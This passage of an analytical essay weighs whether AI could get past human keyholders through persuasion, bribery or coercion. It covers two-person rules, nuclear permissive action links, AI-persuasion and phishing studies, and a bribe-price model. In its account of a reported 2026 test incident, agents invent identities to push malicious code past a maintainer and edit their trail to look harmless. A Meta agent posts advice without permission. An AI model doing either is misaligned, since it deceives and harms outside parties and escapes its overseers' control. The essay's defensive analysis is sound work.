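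A keyholder also has to be attentive. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a person must approve every action an AI takes, the person may become a rubber stamp. The same could easily happen to a department head who has to approve forty access requests in a morning. People notice things the rules don't cover when they know what normal looks like and have time to question exceptions.

Keyholders can refuse their superiors as well as strangers, and refusing superiors may be the most important thing they do. In August 1991 members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but a leader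 who could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need their cooperation. A company that replaces its system administrator with an obedient program takes a similar risk on a smaller scale. Nobody can bribe the program, but it will copy the whole payroll to a private drive if a senior executive tells it to.

The argument is a case against obedient AI more than against AI in general. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, which would preserve part of the check that human refusal provides. The comparison with coups also has limited application to vaults and archives. A coup needs many people to cooperate, so each of them has something like a partial veto. If any one keyholder can open an archive alone, a refusal by one doesn't stop the others.

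### What the self-interest prediction leaves out

Self-interest leads a keyholder to refuse only if he can see that complying would hurt him. A help-desk worker who resets a password for someone posing as the finance director thinks he is doing his job, and may expect trouble if he refuses. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them, and a limit on persuasion need not apply to manipulation. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting the AI will seem to be in the person's interest, so the main question will be whether they notice that something is wrong. It therefore rejects the comparison to a salesman winning someone over. For example, an administrator who has run an AI's commands for a year without a problem has good reason to run the next one.

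Bribes and threats work by changing the keyholder's interests. Walker needed money and the Soviets paid him for years, so he may well have thought spying was sensible. A technician who installs a recording program to protect his children from a threat would not think he was acting against his own interests. The prediction that people resist acting against their interests therefore applies mainly to keyholders whom an attacker tries to persuade openly.

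Even there, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction offers less reassurance than it seems to, because it compares AI with trained humans, who have persuaded people to help them past many barriers. Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes, who knew what she was risking. An AI no better than her recruiters, but able to approach thousands of people at once, would fit the prediction and still be a serious problem. The claim that people resist when compliance costs them is stronger than Narayanan and Kapoor's, and there is less evidence for it.

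The best reply is that an organisation has some control over what its keyholders stand to lose. Suppose a help desk worker must ring every caller back on a known number before resetting a password, and can be sacked for skipping the call. The worker no longer has to judge whether the voice is genuine. Any caller, genuine or not, who asks him to skip the call is asking him to risk his job, and he can see that. The attacker now has to persuade someone to act knowingly against his own interest, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be hard for AI.

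This is a good reply where tricks are concerned, provided staff can refuse without much trouble. If the real finance director shouts at staff who ring back, and nobody checks whether they did, they won't follow the rule. Ringing back also helps only if the attacker can't intercept the call. Against bribes, the same approach could include rewarding people for reporting an offer, which should persuade some to do so. The approach does very little for a technician whose children are under threat.

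## The case that design can take judgement out of the path

Engineers would protect the technician whose children are under threat by making sure he can't do what the stranger wants, and they apply the same idea to every keyholder. They try to ensure that a keyholder who has been fooled still can't do what the attacker wants, so they don't need to know whether a clever enough attacker could fool a particular person.

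In the earlier example, an attacker had a 64% chance of success against twenty keyholders who each had a 5% chance of giving in. Suppose the company reorganises the work so that only two keyholders remain, and they must act together. If each still has a 5% chance of giving in and their weaknesses are independent, the attacker's chance falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Independence is a large assumption, but even if whatever sways one always sways the other, the attacker's chance is only 5%.

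### Splitting the key and splitting the work

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles, including "separation of privilege". If a lock needs two keys, different people can hold them, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose what the lock protects. A bank's safe-deposit box works this way. The principle covers people who are fooled as well as people who knowingly betray trust, so the designer doesn't have to guess which will happen.

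In their 1987 paper *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, David Clark and David Wilson described a related principle from business practice, separation of duty. A company divides an operation into parts and requires that "each subpart be executed by a different person". When it buys something, for example, one employee places the order, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice and a fourth pays. A clerk who invents a supplier won't get it paid, because nobody else will have recorded a delivery. Each person has the previous one's work to check, whereas two people with two keys might both trust the same forged request.

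### The lock inside a nuclear weapon

Around 1960, American inspectors in Europe found an aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons and ready to take off, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The inspectors asked him what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to leave. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

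The United States responded by developing permissive action links, or PALs, which are coded locks built into the weapons. A 1961 memo describes a prototype with a decoder deep inside the weapon and a cable running to a connector that the crew could reach. The decoder kept the arming circuits disconnected until it received the right code, so the weapon could not build up the electrical charge that sets off its explosives. Some early PALs were mechanical combination locks, and later versions of those locks let two people each know half the combination.

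The details of modern PALs are secret, but published accounts describe codes of six or twelve digits. A computer could run through all million six-digit codes in an instant, so the lock limits the number of guesses. After too many wrong codes, the weapon disables itself and has to go back to the factory. If the lock allowed ten guesses, an attacker would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a random six-digit code and a 1 in 100 billion chance of hitting a twelve-digit one. Tampering with the lock also disables the weapon, which is meant to make bypassing it no easier than guessing the code. By the late 1980s, specialists believed that even a thief with the weapon's drawings and the skills of a national laboratory couldn't set it off without the code.

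When a nuclear weapon is locked with a permissive action link (PAL), neither its guards nor the officer in charge of it has the code. Higher headquarters holds the code and sends it out when it wants the weapon unlocked. An attacker might convince a guard that the weapon must go off to save the world, bribe him, or threaten his family, but the guard still couldn't arm it. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, includes "rogue (or pressured) U.S. troops" among the people a PAL stops, although he says the original worry was America's allies.

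The guard could still help thieves steal the weapon for its uranium or plutonium, or he could ruin it by entering wrong codes. PALs also never covered the whole arsenal. The Navy's missile submarines did not have them and relied instead on procedures that required most of the crew to take part.

A PAL leaves the crew able to refuse. The weapon can't be used without the code, but someone still has to enter it and drop the bomb or fire the missile. The design therefore stops people from acting without authorization while keeping a check on bad orders, which would be lost if a machine that carried out every order replaced the crew. Designers of other barriers could copy this feature more often than they do.

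### Where the decision went

Somebody still has to decide whether to use the weapon, but PALs moved that decision from the sentry to the president and the officers who hold and release the codes. They are fewer and better protected than sentries, and a stranger can't easily reach them by telephone. But a president who believed a false warning of attack could have a genuine code sent out, which would unlock the weapon.

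The military also couldn't keep the codes in one place, because an enemy could then make the whole arsenal useless by destroying that place. Each extra location made the codes more likely to survive but also added keyholders. Declassified documents confirm that presidents have also delegated some of their authority to use nuclear weapons.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe the same problem in computers. To find out whether a user called O'Hara can read a file, you have to check whether he has permission, whether he can change the permissions, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. If a company follows this chain far enough, it reaches either a person with discretion or a rule that nobody can alter. An attacker can't persuade anyone to change such a rule, but the company can't make an exception for the auditor who needs files tonight either.

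### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

A lock also doesn't restrain people who already have the code. American Minuteman nuclear missiles had a coded lock in their launch equipment. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had set the code to 00000000 because it worried more about delaying a launch than about an unauthorised one. The code supposedly stayed that way until 1977. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about this, the military replied that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used" to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

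Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's manuals. According to the 1973 manual, the code switches in the launch centre were normally set to 00000000. The launch checklist had no step for entering a different code before the crew turned the enable switch. Blair says such a step first appeared in the March 1978 checklist. He also quotes the declassified official history for 1977 of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. It describes a plan to remove the enable code from the launch centres and send it with the launch order instead. This would prevent an unauthorised launch while one of the two crew members slept.

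Blair was a party to the dispute and chose which extracts to quote, but they support him well. The official history also makes the exact digits less important, because if the crew already had the code in the launch centre, a random number would have hindered them no more than eight zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, points out that this lock was not a PAL, because it controlled the launcher rather than the warhead. The case is therefore not evidence that PALs failed.

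It does show that a lock can work as designed and still achieve very little if the people who run it don't want it. Senior generals had disliked coded locks from the start. According to the 2025 mailing-list post *When your security is too secure*, they saw President Kennedy's order to install them as a sign that he distrusted the military.

### Rules that even a superintelligence could not break

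In the most ambitious version of the engineers' view, machines would check mathematical proofs before allowing anything dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, expect advanced AI to be able to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail. They therefore think it is risky for a small group of people to control something as destructive as a nuclear weapon, and they don't want an AI to control it either. They propose putting the rules into secure hardware instead.

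Tegmark and Omohundro start from the fact that no amount of intelligence allows anyone to prove a false theorem or do something impossible. A proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check, and a program of about 300 lines can check proofs from almost any area of mathematics. People could therefore accept software from an AI they don't trust if a trusted checker confirmed a proof that the software met a written specification. Under this plan, powerful computer chips would run only software that came with such a proof. Drones and DNA synthesisers would carry out only actions that met the rules, and their hardware would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. Separate rules, called "meta-contracts", would govern how people could change the other rules, for example by voting.

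They also argue that nothing weaker is enough, because if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile superintelligence may well find it. The reasoning is right for a completely described finite machine, although a proof might exist and be too long for anyone to find. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark concludes that it should be illegal to build AI with human-level general abilities without at least quantitative limits on its risk.

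### What a proof leaves to people

The main objection is that a proof covers only the system as modelled. For example, seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware, and its developers have a machine-checked proof that it behaves as specified. But *What the Proofs Assume*, seL4's own account of the proofs, lists the hardware and the start-up code among the things assumed to be correct. It also notes that the proof that secrets don't leak does not cover timing, so an attacker might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

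*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 after engineers used a verification tool to rule out internal faults in its landing software. Yet about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a popular software-testing tool objects that proving something safe in a model of the world still leaves the problem of showing that the model is accurate.

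These critics are most convincing about the grandest proposals, such as proving that a piece of DNA is harmless to humans, which would require far more biology than anyone knows. A commenter on the essay complains that it ignores narrower goals, such as a synthesiser that can't make certain known pathogens. Omohundro, replying under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, says that engineers only have to verify the systems they have designed to be verifiable, not every possible system. A barrier is a good candidate for this approach because "the vault opens only after two valid codes arrive" is much easier to specify than "the vault never contributes to any harm".

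Even a simple specification can fail to stop an attacker who goes through a person, though. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But an attacker who talks the help desk into resetting a password has valid credentials, so the computer can let him in and still meet the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro do include password resets among the things that need securing. A stricter specification could require that the password go to its rightful owner, but the computer can't tell who that is unless a person or another system confirms it.

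Tegmark and Omohundro also repeat the story of the eight zeros as an example of the poor security they want to fix. One of their examples of provably compliant hardware is a lock that opens only with the correct key, but a lock with the code 00000000 would meet that specification.

Their plan still relies on people to write the specifications, and people would presumably install the hardware. Someone would also have to deal with emergencies. If a proof-checking vault jams during a fire, the contents burn unless somebody can override it, and that person is a keyholder. Putting changes to a vote makes the voters keyholders. Omohundro wants social mechanisms to resist manipulation too, but a proof about a voting procedure can show only that the system counted the votes correctly, not that nobody deceived the voters.

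Moving the decisions this way still helps considerably. A committee can spend months on a specification and let outsiders look for mistakes, whereas a help-desk worker has a few minutes with a caller who says he is in a hurry. Good design can leave attackers with fewer people to target and give those people more time to think, though it probably can't close the human route completely.

### Does the person decide, verify or carry out?

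Anyone can check how much judgement a design has removed by asking whether the person at each human step decides, verifies or only carries out a task. Someone who decides chooses what happens, so an attacker who changes her mind changes the result. Someone who verifies compares something with a fixed standard, for example by checking whether two numbers match, and another person could repeat the check. If someone only carries out a task, that task can't open the barrier or change who may open it, whatever she believes.

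The company archive shows how a redesign can change these roles.

| Step | At present | After a redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting a password | The help-desk worker decides whether the caller is genuine | He verifies it by ringing a number from the staff list |
| Storing backups | The operator has both the copies and the key, so he decides who can read them | He carries out the copying but never has the key |
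| Installing an update | The installer decides whether the file is safe | He carries out the installation, and the computer rejects files without the supplier's digital signature |
| Approving access | The department head decides | She still decides, but a second person must agree |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so the third change moves the decision to whoever signs updates at the supplier. The fourth still requires someone to decide whether a new consultant needs access to the payroll, because no fixed standard can cover that question.

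If the help-desk worker can tick a box without ringing anyone, he still decides whether the check happens. The system could instead place the call itself and block the password reset until someone answers and confirms the request.

The test has to be what people are able to do, not what their jobs require. Minuteman crews were supposed to carry out orders, but if Blair is right, the code panel did nothing before 1977 to stop them from deciding for themselves.

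### Where the three views part

Almost everyone can agree that some people are easy to fool and that good design helps. The three views disagree on four points:

1. **How far AI systems can move people to act.** People who think the human route is always open expect greater intelligence to overcome even a keyholder's fear of prison. Those who think people resist expect persuasion to weaken sharply once compliance has a real cost. The engineers have the least at stake here, except where a person still decides.
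2. **What it takes to buy or coerce an insider.** The dispute is over how often bribes and threats succeed, and whether an AI could find the right people and approach them without anyone reporting it.
3. **What two-person rules achieve.** The engineers' arithmetic works best if an attacker has to turn each person separately. If one forged order convinces both, or the second person signs whatever the first has signed, the rule adds much less than it seems to.
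4. **Whether a credential can be impossible to give away.** If it can, a tricked employee has nothing useful to read out over the telephone. Believers in the human route reply that the attacker will ring whoever replaces lost credentials instead.

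## How far AI systems can move people to act

People disagree most about whether keyholders would comply with requests that would make them lose a great deal, so this section orders the experiments by how much participants lost by complying. Researchers have good evidence about changes of opinion and gifts of less than a pound, much less about people who lost money or gave away secrets, and almost none about people guarding a real barrier.

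### Opinions, which cost nothing to change

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how much more each kind of persuader moved opinions than the control chat.

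| Persuader | Preparation | Extra shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics, and typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
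| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to supply plenty of information | About 13 |

The AI models beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four had been world champions, and the most persuasive of them stood to win £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

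Coaching didn't help the debaters much. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about a point, which could be chance. They were 6.0 points less persuasive than the AI in the same experiment before coaching, and 4.1 points less persuasive after.

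Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled older comparisons in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* and found practically no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. The analysis covered only a few studies, and the results depended heavily on the model, the type of conversation and the subject. This average is a poor guide to the best current models, but it is a good reason not to assume that every AI system is exceptionally persuasive.

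The changes of opinion also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human effect. This fading may matter less for security than for politics, because a help-desk worker can reset a password in a couple of minutes, and an attacker needs the worker to stay convinced only that long.

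Two other results bear on the claim that smarter attackers manipulate people better. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and traced much of the models' persuasive power to extra training and better prompts, which raised it by as much as 51%. An attacker may therefore be able to get a more persuasive model that is no more intelligent. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The model was as good at making people believe the theory as at talking them out of it, and its standard safeguards made little difference. A model could in principle convince an administrator that her company is hiding a danger when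 it isn't, but participants in the study only had to report a belief, whereas an attacker would need the administrator to act on one.

### When the AI has to type like a person

In the second experiment, the AI models answered in under a second with an average of 294 words when their length and pace were not restricted, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace in another set of conversations, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, a result directly useful to defenders. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

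The slowed AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and it didn't matter much whether the claims were true. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false.

So the AI's advantage over experts seems to come from how much it says. At human speed, the models chose their words about as well as a coached champion did. This weakens the argument from speed of thought, at least for current systems, since an AI that did nineteen years of thinking during a telephone call would still have to speak one word at a time.

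An organisation controls the pace of many of its conversations. A help desk could accept requests only through a form with room for 50 words, and reply to each message after a fixed delay. Someone who has really forgotten a password needs fewer words, so honest staff would lose little except time. Moving to the telephone also limits an AI, but less tightly, because people speak at roughly 150 words a minute and the slowed AI wrote about 33.

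Limiting the length and speed of an AI's messages may offer defenders only limited protection. The restricted AI still moved opinions by nearly ten points, and human fraudsters regularly get past keyholders at human speed. Slowing one conversation also doesn't stop an attacker from holding thousands at once, each with the skill of a debating champion. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it doesn't show which a help desk should restrict. Most importantly, the experiment measured only opinions, and there is evidence that persuading people to act works differently.

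### Signatures and small gifts

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the signing rate above that of a control group by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

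The conversations that changed opinions the most did not lead to the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation style, the two effects were almost uncorrelated. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, supplying information about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI combine all the techniques.

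The help desk's 50-word form limits how many facts an AI can supply, but facts don't seem to be what gets people to act. The form may still be worth having because it takes so little effort, though nobody has shown that it would prevent bad password resets.

The AI increased signing mostly by getting people who already supported the cause to act, rather than by recruiting opponents. If the same is true of keyholders, a persuasive AI is less likely to sway a loyal backup operator than it is to sway an administrator who already thinks her employer is behaving badly but hasn't acted. This would also fit the spy cases, in which many of the spies were willing before anyone approached them.

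In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Others talked to the model Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

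The result shows that AI's advantage extends from opinions to actions. It is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about self-interest. The donors did end up poorer, and the AI got over three times as much out of them as professionals did, but many people are glad to give a few pence to charity. The result also can't show how quickly the advantage shrinks as the cost to donors rises, because the researchers never raised it above a pound.

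### People who lost out by believing an AI

In February 2025, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues tested what happens when a persuader works against the listener, in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. They recruited 1,242 Americans for a ten-question online quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some people took the quiz alone. Others had a chat partner, either a human or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The most accurate quiz takers won £10, twice the basic fee, so believing a false argument reduced their chance of winning the bonus. The most successful human persuaders could also win £10.

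People who worked alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Participants had read a mild warning in the instructions that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, false arguments reduced accuracy by 17.5 percentage points.

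Quiz takers became harder to fool over time. Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each later question. After a quiz taker had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, she tended to follow Claude less, with compliance at 60.5% compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders saw no such drop. This supports Mercier's claim that people stop listening to a source that has misled them, but such learning gives less protection to a keyholder when a single mistake is enough to open the archive.

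The quiz rules also banned looking anything up. A help-desk worker who doubts a caller can ring the finance director, so he is in a much better position than the quiz takers if he remembers to do it. The experiment measured how well an AI can trick people, but it didn't really test the view that people resist when complying would hurt them, because each quiz taker who followed a false argument thought she was improving her chance of the bonus.

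The evidence conflicts on what a deceptive AI sounds like. Schoenegger and colleagues found signs that words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", made Claude more persuasive. In the later experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI models used fewer such words than the humans and still won. Staff who learn to distrust a confident tone might therefore miss the more persuasive systems.

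### Clicks, calls and a week of friendly messages

Phishing experiments come closer to what attackers do. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues emailed 101 people recruited around universities. An ordinary phishing message got 12% of its recipients to click on a link. Messages by human experts got 54%, as did messages that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. AI messages with some human help got 56%.

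These figures are out of date, since the models behind them are about two years old, and they were never very precise. Each group had about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails and had nothing to lose by clicking. The finding about effort has held up better. The experts wrote one message for their whole group, while the AI searched the web for each recipient and found accurate, useful information about 88% of them. Heiding and his co-authors estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large. That supports the argument that an attacker with average persuasive skill can succeed by trying a great many people.

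Revealing a secret goes a step further than clicking on a link. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and Castro, 2024) describes a system, built from publicly available AI tools, that telephones people and tries to talk them into revealing sensitive information. In a controlled experiment with 240 people, many revealed the information, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned about such calls. The calls ran at the speed of speech, so the system evidently didn't need to flood people with text to persuade them. However, participants in the experiment didn't have to answer to an employer for what they revealed.

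Romance-baiting scams take much longer, because a criminal spends weeks building a friendship or love affair by text message before steering the target into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside the criminal organisations that run these scams, many of them victims of trafficking. In one organisation the researchers mapped, 87% of staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust, which is done almost entirely through text conversation.

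The researchers then had 22 people exchange messages for a week with two partners. The participants believed that both were human, but one was an AI. They reported more trust in the AI, and 46% complied with its requests, compared with 18% for the human operator. That is about ten people against four, so a repeat could easily produce a smaller gap. The experiment also did not test the theft itself, which senior staff carry out in real scams. Popular safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, presumably because they looked like friendly chat.

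Unlike in the week of messages, the AI in the quiz lost influence as time passed. The quiz takers kept meeting claims they could recognise as false, whereas a person chatting with a new friend may have nothing to check. Time alone probably doesn't protect a keyholder. A waiting period before a new contact gets access is more useful if somebody uses it to check whether the contact exists.

Real victims of these scams often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so people do comply with requests that seriously harm them. But they comply because they expect to get rich, so the scams are weak evidence about whether people would comply if they knew what they stood to lose.

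### A maintainer who refused

The experiments so far used volunteers who had nothing to guard. In July 2026 some AI agents approached real keyholders, though no one had planned it. Security staff at AISI noticed data leaving one of their test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the staff had been running a routine test that asked agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network.

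AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such an action, although most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The project's maintainers, who may be volunteers or staff, are keyholders because they approve each change before it reaches users. The agent researched them, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer for approval. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused to approve it.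 The agent also messaged people directly. One member of the public suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment built for the purpose.

AISI had made the behaviour easier by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, because it wanted to see the most the models could do. The public can't use the models in that configuration. Nobody had told the agents either to deceive people or not to. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going outside the task, but in others it misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI doesn't yet know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought it was in a fictional test. The agents did not break out of their test environment, and AISI has found no resulting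 harm.

The incident is still valuable evidence that an AI system may try to work through people on its own when a technical problem is hard. Writers on superintelligence had predicted this, but until recently they had to rely on thought experiments.

It also supports the view that people can resist, because a keyholder noticed something odd while doing their job and refused. But one refusal is too little evidence to estimate how often such attempts succeed. Even ten refusals in a row would be consistent with a success rate as high as 26%, since an attacker with that rate would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. AISI does not treat the outcome as reassuring either. It says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because only people's alertness prevented the harm.

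### Bad advice with nobody behind it

An AI can also lead a keyholder to do damage when no one is attacking. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta followed an AI agent's faulty technical advice and exposed a large amount of sensitive company and user data to employees not authorised to see it. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, someone asked a question on an internal forum, a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it, and the agent posted an answer without permission. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, instead reports that the engineer put a routine query to the agent. In both accounts, the exposure lasted about two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that "no user data was mishandled".

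The agent hadn't persuaded anyone in the sense the experiments measure. It made no appeal and had no story to maintain, and the engineer was trying to solve a work problem. Someone wary of strangers has no particular reason to distrust a tool their company provides. Self-interest didn't protect the data either, because nobody involved seems to have known that the advice would expose it.

Human colleagues give bad advice too, and no one has published figures showing whether AI makes such accidents more common. The case matters mainly because an attacker could exploit the same trust. Someone who could influence what an administrator's AI assistant tells her wouldn't have to phone her or invent a finance director. A hostile AI in the assistant's place could mislead her even more easily. An organisation can reduce the danger by checking what a change will do before it takes effect, whoever suggested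 it, since that check doesn't depend on how convincing the suggestion was.

### The experiment nobody has run

Nobody has measured how often trained, warned keyholders would breach a duty because an AI asked them to, despite serious personal consequences. The petition signers had no duty to break, and the quiz takers didn't realise they were hurting themselves. AISI's incident involved real duties, but it wasn't an experiment and had no comparison group. Until someone measures this, both sides can explain all the existing results.

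Researchers could run such an experiment ethically by recruiting help-desk workers and system administrators who agree to unannounced tests at some point in the next six months. Each participant would get the usual security training, a login to a decoy archive, and a written rule never to share the login. The archive would be empty, so a breach would harm nobody.

To make giving away the login costly, the researchers would set aside money for each participant and pay it to her at the end unless she had given the login away. They would choose the sum at random from £0, £50, £500 and £2,000. No participant could finish poorer than she started, but most would be very sorry to lose £2,000 that was almost theirs. The participants' employers would never learn what they did.

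Either an AI or a skilled human would then approach her, with the same information about her and the same amount of time. Half of the approaches would use deception, such as a false identity. In the other half, the persuader would openly ask her to break the rule and argue that she should. The researchers would record whether she gave way, refused or reported the approach, and how quickly.

If those who expect people to resist are right, open requests should almost never succeed at £500 or £2,000, whether an AI or a human makes them. If the AI still succeeded fairly often at £2,000 while the human persuaders failed, that would be the first strong evidence for the human route. With deceptive approaches, the sum could easily make hardly any difference.

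The experiment would need about 4,500 people. Telling a 5% success rate from a 1% rate takes about 280 people per group, and there would be sixteen groups, one for each combination of four sums of money, two kinds of persuader and two kinds of approach. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more people than that, but help-desk workers are much harder to find than people who answer online surveys. Using only the £0 and £2,000 groups would halve the number.

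The persuaders would also need limits, such as a ban on using a participant's health, family or debts. A supervisor would need to be able to stop any conversation that became distressing. The researchers should also keep the transcripts private. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of theirs, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their results to train a more persuasive AI.

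Volunteers who know that a test is coming will be more alert than most staff, so the experiment would probably underestimate how often attacks succeed. Losing £2,000 is also much less serious than going to prison, and researchers could only guess whether the trend continues at that level. No ethics committee would let them threaten a participant's children, so the evidence on coercion has to come from real crimes.

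## What it takes to bribe, recruit or coerce an insider

Bribing a keyholder doesn't require fooling him, so a cleverer attacker may not be better at it. A backup operator has the same debts and fear of prison whoever makes the offer. If money, trust and the risk of exposure set his price, a superintelligent attacker would have to pay roughly what a gang of thieves pays. People who think an attacker can always get in through an insider reply that a cleverer one would find someone cheaper or persuade the operator to take less.

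### When a bribe is worth taking

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people commit crimes when they expect to gain more than the likely punishment would cost them. With an extra term for conscience, the same reasoning suggests that a keyholder accepts a bribe if

B > pL + M.

B is the bribe, p is the chance that the keyholder is caught, L is what he would lose if caught, and M is the moral cost, the sum that would compensate him for betraying people who trust him. These are all his own estimates, so a camera he doesn't know about can't deter him, though it may catch him.

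Suppose the backup operator earns $50,000 a year. He thinks he has a 20% chance of getting caught, values the job and the years he would lose at $400,000, and would need another $30,000 to overcome his moral objections. His price is then 0.2 × $400,000 + $30,000, or $110,000, so he would refuse a bribe equal to a year's salary. The table shows how his price would change.

| Change | Term it moves | His new price |
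|---|---|---|
| Logs that he can't edit double his chance of getting caught | p, from 20% to 40% | $190,000 |
| A longer prison sentence adds $100,000 to his loss | L, to $500,000 | $130,000 |
| A pay rise of $10,000 a year, in a job he expects to keep for ten years | L, to $500,000 | $130,000 |
| Better treatment doubles his loyalty | M, to $60,000 | $140,000 |
| A grudge removes his loyalty | M, to zero | $80,000 |

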